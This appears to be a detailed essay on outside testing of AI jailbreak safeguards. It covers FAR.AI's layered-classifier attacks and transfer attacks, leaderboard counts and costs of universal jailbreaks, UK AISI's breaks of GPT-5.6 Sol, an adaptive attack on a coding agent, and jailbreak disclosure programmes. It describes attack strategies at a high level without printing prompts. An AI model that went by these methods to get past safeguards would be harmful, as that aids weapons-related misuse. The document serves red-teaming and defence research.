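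The two teams also disagree about what an output classifier should read. FAR.AI showed it only the answer, so that text in the request couldn't fool both the input and output classifiers at once. Anthropic dropped that design after attackers exploited it. Its classifier now reads the request as well, so *STACK* gives little evidence about Anthropic's current design. FAR.AI expects that real pipelines may use both kinds of output classifier.

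The warning about zero success rates does carry over. A pipeline that stops every standard attack may still fail against someone who studies how its layers fit together. FAR.AI later found flaws in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by working through their safeguards one layer at a time, though with different techniques, which suggests the approach works beyond small open models.

McKenzie and colleagues also argue that a time-limited exercise with human red-teamers can make a system look much safer than it is, and Anthropic's own tests support this. Participants in one Anthropic bounty sent 569,000 queries to an intermediate version of its new classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. Expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find some, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

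### Advice to defenders

Most of FAR.AI's recommendations follow from what helped its attack. The direct version relied on knowing which layer had blocked a request, so McKenzie and colleagues advise developers to make all refusals look alike and take about the same time. Developers can even out the timing by sending a request through every stage even after an early classifier has flagged it. This should add little computing if the system blocks few requests.

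Hiding which layer blocked a request makes it harder for honest users to learn why the system refused them, which they may want to know. Claude Fable 5 tells users when it has passed a blocked request to a weaker model. This notice helps users with legitimate questions, but it presumably also lets attackers distinguish a classifier's block from the model's own refusal. Hiding the information also gives only partial protection, because the transferred attack didn't depend on knowing which layer had blocked a request.

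To defend against transfer attacks, McKenzie and colleagues recommend making deployed classifiers unlike anything an attacker can download, for example by training them on private data or starting from an unpublished model. They also recommend that developers keep tight control of the classifiers. In their summary for a general audience, they add that companies should keep their filter models strictly separate from publicly available ones.

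### Open pipelines since *STACK*

Other researchers have since built and tested their own stacks. Luo and Han tested 19 attacks and 15 defences, alone and in combination, and released their code. No single defence was best at everything. Their most protective combination used five guard models and an extra instruction to the guarded model. It cut attack success by an average of 97.4% across five attacks but added about two seconds to each response. A much lighter pair, WildGuard and Meta's small PromptGuard, cut attack success by 86.7% with no measurable delay.

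They chose these combinations using older models, then tested them on two newer ones, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The test used 200 HarmBench requests, few of which overlapped with the JailbreakBench requests used earlier. The heavy combination cut attack success by 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96.3% on Gemini, and the light pair cut it by 90.4% and 84.8%. On 250 harmless prompts, the heavy combination refused about 8% and the light pair 1.2%. A company could use these figures to decide how many refusals of harmless requests it will accept in exchange for extra protection.

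*STACK* also gives reason to distrust figures like these. Luo and Han chose their attacks by how well they worked on models with no added defences, and acknowledge that this could miss attacks aimed at a particular defence. By the same method, FAR.AI's Gemma 2 pipeline would have scored a 100% reduction on ClearHarm, yet the STACK attack got through it 71% of the time. Luo and Han's ranking is a good guide to which combinations stop known attacks, but someone still needs to try attacks aimed specifically at the recommended ones, and the open code makes that easy.

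Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked their seven-layer stack with automated attacks tuned to the defences they were testing. They also show how misleading a test with a single attack can be. The guard classifier let through only 3% of their main attack but 19% of a different automated attack, which had about one thirtieth of the search budget.

Their work also shows that repeating these tests may not give exactly the same results. They sent the same 700 prompts through the same defences again, with the model set to choose its most likely next word every time, and 6.3% of the answers changed. Tiny differences in how a computer groups its calculations can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and the rest of the answer then changes too. Other researchers can use an open pipeline to run the same system, but their numbers will probably differ slightly.

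Both teams built their own stacks instead of reusing FAR.AI's, so neither study replicates *STACK*. A repeat by people with no connection to FAR.AI or UK AISI would be useful, especially one with a streaming classifier. The parts for this now exist. *NExT-Guard* (2026) compares several streaming safeguards, including the open Qwen3Guard-Streaming models, and presents a way to build one from an existing classifier without word-by-word training labels.

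### A place for attackers to practise?

One objection is that an open pipeline is as useful to attackers as to researchers. Attackers can practise on it indefinitely without risking a ban, then try the resulting attack on a real product. FAR.AI's own transfer experiment shows that this is plausible, since a third of the requests got through a pipeline that nobody had used to prepare the attack.

Withholding FAR.AI's code would have done little to hinder a capable attacker. The practice pipeline in the same experiment was a public chat model with very simple instructions, which an attacker could put together without FAR.AI's help, and Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard were already free to download. Withholding the code would also have left other researchers unable to check the 71% figure. Publishing a detailed attack is a separate decision with its own risks.

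Defenders gain most from public testing when they use the open guards themselves. A small company that puts WildGuard around its chatbot can't hide its classifier, because attackers already have an exact copy. It needs to know that WildGuard failed completely against one published attack, and it is most likely to find out through public testing. *Stephen Casper*, FAR.AI's page on one of the UK AISI researchers behind *STACK*, summarises a paper that argues more broadly about open models that real progress on safety needs open research methods and evaluations, not just published weights.

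McKenzie and colleagues published FAR.AI's open pipeline, and in the same paper they advise large developers not to expose their deployed classifiers or "close siblings" of them, whether by releasing weights or by offering the classifier as a separate service. The two positions are consistent because FAR.AI's pipeline isn't a copy of anyone's product, but together they limit what open testing can achieve. The more closely a public stand-in resembles a commercial pipeline, the more outsiders can learn about that product from testing it, and the more useful it is to attackers for practice. If developers follow the advice, public researchers will always be testing systems that differ from the ones people most want to understand.

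I think the case for stand-ins like FAR.AI's is strong, because nearly everything in them was already public. The case for a faithful copy of Anthropic's or OpenAI's classifiers would be much weaker, and testing those probably has to happen under restricted access, which makes the work less open. Where to draw the line depends on how quickly attacks become less likely to transfer as the practice pipeline becomes less like the target. *STACK* measured transfer for one pair of pipelines. Researchers could measure it for many more using only public models, and cost is unlikely to prevent this, since each prepared attack takes about $30 of computing.

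## What have outside tests of deployed safeguards found?

Outsiders have broken some commercial products by combining publicly known techniques, and finding the combinations cost under $100. Other products stopped all of the same attacks, but experts who adapted to the safeguards still got past at least one of them within hours.

### Anthropic's classifier challenge

Anthropic had outsiders attack its first Constitutional Classifiers in two large early tests. In the first, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours over two months trying to get a protected Claude model to answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on all ten, and nobody found one. But the version they attacked refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic revised it.

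In February 2025 Anthropic put the revised system online for about a week and let anyone attack it. The challenge had eight levels, each with a forbidden question about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with the system over an estimated 3,700 hours. Four passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak.

The two results are consistent. When none of 183 people succeeds, the true success rate among people like them could be as high as 1.6%. The rate in the public challenge was one in 339, or 0.3%, well below that limit. The comparison is rough because the two groups attacked different versions under different rules, but the failure of 183 people wasn't strong evidence that the next few hundred would fail too.

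### The AI Security Leaderboard

Anthropic's challenge covered one company's system. For FAR.AI's leaderboard, Timm and colleagues ran one set of attacks on the products of four companies in June and July 2026. The set included 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones. Each attack was a fixed combination of techniques into which they could insert any harmful request.

The team wrote 72 requests for each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical requests that outside specialists had reviewed, and half were simpler requests with an obvious harmful purpose. To save money, the team first tried each attack on only eight requests per domain. If an attack worked on at least four, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it worked on half of those, on all 72. They called an attack a universal jailbreak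 if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert attacks | Total | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,200 |
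| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,200 |

Grok's total of 448 is the number of combinations that passed the test, not the number of separate weaknesses, because two attacks that differ in one small detail count as two. Many of the expert's 385 are probably similar, since the expert kept reusing techniques that had worked well. The totals also depend on the mix of attacks. On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, so a pool with more expert attacks would have produced a larger total from the same model.

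The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random attacks, but more effectively. On Grok and Gemini, random and expert attacks did best in nearly the same domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93. A regulator with little money could therefore use a cheap random search to decide which domains its experts should test, at least for models that fail this often.

Timm and colleagues calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing their spending on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. They also estimated the cost for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak, tries each candidate on a few requests, confirms promising ones on about 100 and then stops. Outside biology, this second estimate, which allows for near-duplicates, ranges by domain from $102 to $206 on Grok and from $307 to $581 on Gemini. Both estimates assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software,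 so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that worked in every domain tested, but the technical results don't support this. Neither search found a universal biology jailbreak on Grok 4.5, and the random search found none on Gemini either.

The biology result is uncertain because of how the team scored the answers. A small language model, GPT-5.4-mini, checked whether each answer complied, addressed the request and contained enough of the harmful points on a checklist. The team reviewed 600 answers by hand and found that GPT-5.4-mini had wrongly counted only 2.3% of failed attempts as jailbreaks but had missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks overall and 33% of those in biology.

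Errors of this size could change the result, because an attack has to score at least 75% to pass the test. If the software missed a third of successes at random, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and fail. The misses probably aren't random, because the same software confirmed ten universal biology jailbreaks on an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in cyber, where the software missed 11% of successes.

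The zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI are unlikely to be the result of missed jailbreaks. The team also reviewed 100 randomly chosen answers from each of two older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after a second look judged that none was a successful jailbreak.

### How to read a null result

Suppose that a share p of all random combinations would be universal jailbreaks on a given model. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

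(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

If 1,000 random attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so a rate of 0.3% would mean about 300,000 universal jailbreaks. If the random sample is representative, FAR.AI's result is consistent with anywhere from zero to about 300,000 of them on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

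The same formula gives 0.6% for the 500 expert attacks, but that figure means much less. One person chose those attacks, so they aren't a random sample. The 0.3% also applies only to attacks built from the same 67 techniques by the same random method. It isn't an upper limit on the success rate of new techniques, or of attackers who change approach after each refusal.

FAR.AI's figure of $14,200 comes from the same reasoning. At a success rate of 0.3%, an attacker would need about 333 attempts on average, and Timm and colleagues estimated what that search would cost. A lucky attacker could succeed on the first try. Timm and colleagues give the same figure for biology on Grok and Gemini, so it mainly reflects how many attacks the team tried. Readers can't use it to tell whether Claude is harder to break than GPT, or whether breaking either would cost $15,000 or $15 million.

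FAR.AI puts the gap between the strongest and weakest models at more than a hundredfold by comparing the $14,200 with Grok's $58, but the team calculated those two figures differently. Its second method gives Grok a median cost of $164 across the five domains, which makes the gap at least 87-fold. That is still very large, and the order of the models stayed the same under every setting the team tried.

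### What the UK institute found in GPT-5.6 Sol

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, but UK AISI found several. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the institute tested the safeguards in several rounds and reported jailbreaks to OpenAI so the company could improve the system. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round, often within hours. Some kept working throughout long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, such as finding software flaws and building attacks that exploit them. The jailbreaks also appeared to leave the model's skills intact.

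This account comes from OpenAI, which has little reason to exaggerate its own product's weaknesses. It also fits UK AISI's earlier work. The Decoder reports that the institute developed a universal jailbreak for the previous model, GPT-5.5, in six hours. FAR.AI later ran its 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak there either.

Both sets of results can be true because the two organisations tested in different ways. FAR.AI chose its attacks in advance and excluded methods that adapt an attack to the target's answers. An expert can work out why a request failed, change it and try again. FAR.AI's test can therefore show that a model is weak, but passing it doesn't show that the model would withstand someone who studies it.

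UK AISI also knew far more about its target than FAR.AI did. OpenAI let the institute read its written policy and the reasoning of the AI model that monitors conversations, and showed it in real time how the classifiers had labelled each request. FAR.AI had the same access as a paying customer. A real attacker would be closer to FAR.AI's position, so hours of work by the institute might correspond to days or weeks for an outsider, though a determined attacker may have months.

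The tests also differed in timing and tasks. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week after its July 9 launch, when OpenAI had already worked on the specific jailbreaks the institute had reported. FAR.AI used ordinary chat requests, with at most one scripted follow-up, rather than long agent tasks. The organisations also use different thresholds for calling a jailbreak universal.

Nobody has separated these explanations by experiment. Adaptation probably matters a lot, since it also broke FAR.AI's open pipeline after standard attacks had failed. A direct test would give UK AISI's experts only customer access to a released model and record how long they took to find a jailbreak. That would show how much the institute's inside knowledge contributes, which would help developers and governments judge how much to worry about a jailbreak found with special access.

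UK AISI has broken the safeguards of every system it tested, so how long an attack takes is a more useful measure than whether it succeeds. In *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies reports that the time its team needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months for some models. He credits the improvement to engineering work on safeguards, and found that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks. FAR.AI's results fit this view, since four leading models differed widely in how well they resisted the same attacks.

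### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

FAR.AI used its collection of 67 attack techniques to propose a requirement for developers, the *Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0*. Under this standard, no known or easily discovered combination of the techniques should let anyone get reliable, practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI chose attacks that some companies already stop, so developers can meet the standard with existing kinds of defence.

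Timm and colleagues say that passing their test doesn't make a model secure. They left out adaptive attacks because searching against a live model for every request and model would have cost too much. For developers that want to pass, they recommend several layers of defence, including monitors that read the model's reasoning and classifiers that read its internal signals.

A minimum like this is useful because a model that refuses direct requests may still be easy to jailbreak. In May 2026 FAR.AI published *Security Stress Test*, a study of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model. The model refused every harmful request that testers made directly, but when they used jailbreaks, they succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken version of this model to draft many of the harmful requests for the leaderboard.

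The standard has weaknesses as a basis for regulation. It doesn't limit over-refusal, so a developer could pass by making its model refuse most questions about chemistry. "Easily discovered" also needs a firmer definition so that companies can know whether they have complied. Developers could train their models against the listed techniques without improving their general resistance, though FAR.AI plans to revise the list.

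Another objection is that a successful jailbreak may not give an attacker anything useful. FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. Anthropic and ETH Zurich have found that jailbreaks sometimes make a model less capable. Timm and colleagues reply that, in newer research, this loss of capability disappears as models improve. For example, in OpenAI's own tests with blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark with the best jailbreak OpenAI had found, and 83.6% without it. This doesn't establish that Grok's or Gemini's answers were accurate, but it is a reason not to rely on jailbroken models being inaccurate.

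FAR.AI argues that every company should meet the same minimum, mainly because attackers can choose their target. Someone whom Claude refuses can try Grok or Gemini, so strong safeguards at two companies protect the public less than their own results suggest. The size of that gap depends on whether the weaker products can give equally dangerous help, which the leaderboard doesn't measure because it compares only safeguards.

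### Attacks on a coding agent

In September 2026, FAR.AI published a test of Qoder CLI, a coding agent, which is a program that uses a language model to write and change software on a user's computer. FAR.AI used an adaptive attack, the kind it had left out of its standard, and got the agent to comply with 27 of 30 malicious cybersecurity requests.

With only 30 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 97%, assuming the requests are typical of what an attacker might ask. Even the lower end would be a serious failure. But this was one attack on one product, so it doesn't show that Qoder is worse than other coding agents, or that agents are generally easier to break than chatbots. The test is useful mainly because it covers adaptive attacks and agents, which the leaderboard does not. A natural next step would be to run the same adaptive attack on several coding agents.

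### Did the tests lead to fixes?

Outside tests have often led to fixes, although outsiders have rarely been able to confirm that the fixes worked. OpenAI reports that it worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak that UK AISI found in GPT-5.6 Sol before launch, but UK AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI also hired four private red-teaming organisations, which had access from June 3, and states that it dealt with all their findings before release. It doesn't name the organisations or give figures for how well their attacks worked before and after the fixes.

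OpenAI has given before-and-after figures for an attack that it found itself. It used more than 700,000 hours of computing on graphics chips, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search for universal jailbreaks. Before OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, the best attack succeeded on 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark. Afterward, it succeeded on none. This shows that a developer can fix a specific weakness, but the 0% applies only to that attack, and OpenAI tested its own fix.

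The GPT-5.5 case shows why it matters that outsiders retest safeguards after a developer changes them. OpenAI changed its safeguards after UK AISI broke them in six hours, but the institute couldn't verify the final configuration, according to The Decoder. FAR.AI later tested GPT-5.5 with a different kind of attack, so its result doesn't establish whether OpenAI's changes fixed the weakness UK AISI found.

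Redesigning a safeguard can improve it more than blocking jailbreaks one at a time, as happened when Anthropic began judging each answer together with its request. FAR.AI and other testers have found Anthropic's and OpenAI's current safeguards much harder to break than their mid-2025 versions. Outside testing probably contributed, but both companies also did a lot of testing themselves, and no published evidence separates the effects of the two.

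FAR.AI has published a rare comparison of how several companies' models changed after one of its own studies came out. In August 2025 it reported that leading models would readily try to persuade people to adopt harmful beliefs or commit crimes, with no jailbreak needed. When it tested newer models in February 2026, those from OpenAI and Anthropic almost never complied on the most extreme topics, such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request. All three companies could have read the first study, so publication alone was not enough to ensure a fix. The timing also doesn't prove that publication caused the improvement in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

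Results can also improve in one domain and not in others. The expert found ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Timm and colleagues found about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more. The improvement in biology suggests that SpaceXAI can strengthen its safeguards when it concentrates on a subject, though FAR.AI doesn't know what the company changed.

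Some known jailbreaks have kept working on newer models. In *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI found that a public jailbreak written for DeepSeek's previous model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Anyone with API access to the model could use it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that in their experience companies dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable and don't promise to act. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Nine months later, FAR.AI found universal chemical weapons jailbreaks on xAI's Grok 4.5. These may be unrelated to the one he reported. On FAR.AI's second cost estimate, chemical weapons were the cheapest of the five domains to jailbreak.

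## Where can a researcher report a jailbreak, and what protects them?

A researcher who finds a universal jailbreak for biological weapons can't safely post it online, because other people could use it before the developer fixes it. The researcher can instead tell the developer privately, but how easy that is depends on the company and the kind of harm the jailbreak enables. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for biology jailbreaks but require secrecy, and Anthropic also has an open, unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have.

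### Paid bounties for biology

OpenAI (2025) opened a biology bounty in July 2025 with ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. The first person to get all ten answered with a single prompt, starting from a fresh chat, would earn $25,000, and the first team to do it with several prompts would earn $10,000. In August OpenAI (2025) repeated the offer for GPT-5 and added the condition that the prompt must not trigger moderation. It took applications for only three weeks.

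For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reduced the questions to five and kept the top reward at $25,000 (*GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). The company invited biology red-teamers it had already vetted and considered applications from others. All participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and their communications.

In July OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the bounty permanent, but kept it private. Since 27 July the programme has covered GPT-5.6 but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI notifies participants of later changes in scope, so outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether the programme now covers GPT-6 Astra, released in September. OpenAI may give a smaller award for a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions.

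Anthropic's equivalent is its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), which it runs through HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties for other firms. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. The top reward was previously $15,000, then $25,000 when Anthropic published *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. The programme began as invitation-only, but anyone can now apply at any time. Participants get free access to a version of Anthropic's most advanced model with the same classifiers that customers face, which they may use only for authorised red-teaming.

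The current questions in both bounties are about biology, so someone with a jailbreak for chemical or nuclear weapons may not qualify for either. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe both bounties more broadly, as covering CBRN weapons in general.

OpenAI pays much more for some conventional security flaws. In November 2026 it raised the top payout in its separate Security Bug Bounty to $172,000 including bonuses, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. That is more than three times the top biology reward. Only exceptional critical findings can earn the full amount, so the comparison is loose, but a skilled tester deciding what to work on would notice the difference.

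### Why general bug bounties exclude jailbreaks

OpenAI excluded jailbreaks from its first bug bounty, which it launched in 2023. It said that safety problems in models are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechTarget. The company asked people to report such problems on a separate form so that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model.

In March OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that don't count as ordinary security flaws. It covers attacks in which text planted by a third party takes over a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. It also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways of evading account bans. Jailbreaks are still out of scope, although OpenAI may reward reports of flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix.

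OpenAI's examples of jailbreaks it won't reward are minor, such as getting the model to use rude language or repeat information that is easy to find with a search engine. A universal jailbreak for chemical weapons is far more serious, so its finder could argue for an exception. But OpenAI decides case by case, and the finder would have to submit the jailbreak before learning whether OpenAI would reward it.

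Google has no jailbreak programme and relies on the reporting tools in its products. Its stated reason, similar to OpenAI's in 2023, is that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this claim, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

Jailbreaks are worth reporting even when they are slow to fix, because a developer can't start fixing one it doesn't know about. Google has a point that fixing them is difficult, and UK AISI expects to find more in GPT-5.6 Sol even after OpenAI's fixes. But OpenAI pays for jailbreaks through its biology bounty, although it can't eliminate them.

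Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks from its main bug bounty, but the policy it published in May 2026 lists an email address for reporting them, and Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) lists another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a researcher who isn't accepted into a bounty, or who refuses to sign the agreement, has nowhere safe to report a CBRN jailbreak. Anthropic's email addresses are a partial exception, since anyone can write to them without signing anything.

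Still, a researcher who does so has little assurance about what will happen next. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports of technical flaws within three business days, but it isn't clear that the promise covers jailbreaks, which both policies exclude. Anthropic also asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem, which for a biological weapons jailbreak could mean sending a working attack by ordinary email.

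### Reports without an answer

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's reporting tools. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and can't find out whether anyone acted. Google also has a separate form for reporting illegal content, where it states that a report may lead to no action. Both tools are for reporting a particular answer, and neither has a place to describe the method that produced it, so they are nearly useless for reporting a universal jailbreak, where the method is what needs fixing.

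SpaceXAI's bounty programme directs reports of model problems to a safety email address. Barton-Cooper sent his October 2025 report to this address and says he received only an automated reply. That reply doesn't show whether anyone read the report or acted on it. His account appears in an article that argues for better reporting channels, so he has a reason to emphasise it, but the complaint is specific and the company could easily answer it.

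Even Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, have had to contact people they knew at a company to get a finding noticed. Most researchers don't have such contacts.

Companies may also have a legal reason not to reply. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that if a developer documents the risks of its models, that record could later help someone sue it for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this may explain some of the silence. They point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in favour of SB 3444, a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, although the company later withdrew its support.

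This shows that OpenAI worries about liability, but it is also one of the two companies that pay for jailbreak reports, which would be strange if fear of lawsuits were the main obstacle. An understaffed safety team is at least as plausible an explanation for an unanswered email, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave allow for that too.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has graded developers' safety practices since 2024, looked at disclosure and bug bounties in its Summer 2026 Safety Index. For risk assessment, its panel of outside experts gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. A C+ means, among other things, that the company takes "little external input".

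These grades are a poor guide to where a researcher can report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind has no jailbreak programme, yet it received the same grade as two companies that have one. The category covers all of a company's risk assessment, so good internal testing can presumably make up for a missing reporting channel.

### Anthropic's open channel for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 in July 2026, after the US government had suspended the model over a reported jailbreak. Its terms differ greatly from the biology bounty's. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other developers whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. When it announced the programme, it said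 it was also creating a team to monitor the most important submission channels around the clock.

| Channel | Jailbreaks covered | Who may take part | Top reward | Secrecy | Publishing and telling other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Bio Bounty (July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks in biology, from GPT-5.6 onwards | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement | No announced right to do either |
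| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | None, apart from case-by-case exceptions | Anyone may apply | Not given at launch | Not given at launch | Not given at launch |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | Universal jailbreaks in biology | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | Non-disclosure agreement, even after a fix | Only with Anthropic's consent |
| Anthropic cyber programme (July 2026) | Cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | Anyone | None | No agreement | May publish once Anthropic agrees the timing; may tell other developers |
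| Anthropic email addresses | Any jailbreak | Anyone | None promised | No agreement | No clear rule on publishing; Anthropic encourages reports to other affected companies |
| Google feedback tools | Individual harmful answers | Any user | None | None stated | None stated |
| Meta | None | No jailbreak programme | None | None stated | None stated |
| SpaceXAI email address | Model problems in general | Anyone | None promised | None stated | None stated |

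Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks because it came under more outside pressure over them, not because these jailbreaks are less dangerous. The timing supports their explanation, but differences between cybersecurity and biology could also justify different rules. Publishing a software flaw helps defenders fix their own systems, a long-held view that Anthropic cites in the post announcing its cyber programme. The public can do much less in response to a published method for making a pathogen more dangerous.

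That difference is a good reason to keep the model's harmful answers secret, but a weaker reason to forbid a researcher from saying, after a fix, that a universal biology jailbreak existed.

The lack of payment is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reasoning. The company has written that a researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market if there is no well-paid, legitimate way to report it. A working cyber jailbreak of a leading model would probably find buyers, so the argument applies at least as strongly to cyber as to biology.

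### The quarrel over secrecy

Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty may reveal that the programme exists and that they take part. Without permission, they can't discuss any jailbreak from the programme, even one that Anthropic has fixed. They also can't reveal the test questions, the details of the classifiers, which models they tested or who else took part. Anthropic may indefinitely keep, share and publish everything they submit.

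Anthropic's only stated reason for the agreement is to protect the programme's confidentiality, but a developer has clear reasons to want most of these terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that an unfixed jailbreak has to stay secret, and details of the classifiers are sensitive for the same reason. If the questions leaked, developers could no longer use them as a fair test, and attackers would learn which information a developer considers most dangerous.

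Some secrecy may also be justified after a fix, because the developer may have blocked one version of a jailbreak but left a close variant working, or another company's model may have the same weakness. These are reasons to withhold the prompt, but not to keep the public from learning that someone broke the safeguards or how long the developer took to repair them.

Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and now runs the security firm Luta Security, objects to non-disclosure agreements in bounty programmes generally. She asks why anyone would agree to one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", and points out that the researcher may earn nothing. In June 2026 Anthropic showed her the White House's report on a Fable 5 jailbreak to get her opinion, and she said the company wasn't paying her, according to an account quoted by Willison (2026).

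Her point about payment applies to jailbreak bounties. Despite months of attempts, nobody earned the $15,000 that Anthropic offered in its first large test. Under the current terms, an unsuccessful participant would still have to keep quiet about what they had learned about the safeguards.

Moussouris also helped make coordinated disclosure a standard practice in software security. Coordinated disclosure puts pressure on a company by setting a deadline, usually a few months, after which the researcher can publish. Permanent non-disclosure agreements remove that deadline. If a researcher can never publish without the developer's consent, the developer can take as long as it likes. Legal scholars have found that non-disclosure agreements are weakening coordinated disclosure in conventional cybersecurity as well.

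Secrecy rules may also stop a researcher from warning every company whose models are vulnerable to the same jailbreak. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic encourages researchers to report a shared flaw separately to each affected company, and promises never to restrict such reports. But the terms of its biology bounty forbid participants from disclosing any jailbreak outside the programme without consent. The disclosure policy mainly concerns technical flaws, so the stricter bounty terms may well take priority for a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the position legally ambiguous.

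A participant could ask Anthropic for permission to warn OpenAI. A researcher could instead skip the bounty and email both companies, which would avoid the agreement but forfeit up to $35,000. Neither choice makes sense for the public, because jailbreaks that work on several models are the ones that most need to reach every developer quickly. The agreements can also prevent a participant from warning a government.

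It is less certain whether these terms drive good researchers away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite comments on Hacker News, a technology forum, where most of the reaction to the GPT-5.5 bounty was critical. One user with a strong interest in the subject wrote that signing such an agreement was too much to ask. People who dislike an offer are more likely to comment on it, so the comments don't show how many capable testers stayed away. OpenAI and Anthropic could help answer this by publishing how many people they accept and how many of those then decline to sign.

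Strict terms can also fail to keep flaws secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that this can happen when a company makes excessive legal threats or breaks its commitments, and they give the example of an independent researcher who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities. A researcher who feels cheated may release more, and sooner, than one who has agreed to a disclosure date.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower agreements. Participants would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They could also report a flaw to governments and to any other developer whose model shares it. Such an agreement would protect nearly everything useful to an attacker, provided it also covered the test questions and classifiers. Developers would mainly lose the ability to keep embarrassing failures quiet.

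### What a researcher risks

Most developers' terms of service forbid users from trying to get around safeguards, so a researcher may breach a contract just by testing them. The most likely consequence is losing their account. Automated monitoring can't easily distinguish researchers from attackers, because both send the same requests, and a ban can end a project halfway through. McKenzie and colleagues avoided a ban by getting Anthropic's approval for their experiments, but a researcher without an institution or contacts may struggle to get an answer from the company.

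The main US law on computer misuse, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond the access a person has been given. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under it, and companies can sue, usually if they can show at least $5,000 in losses.

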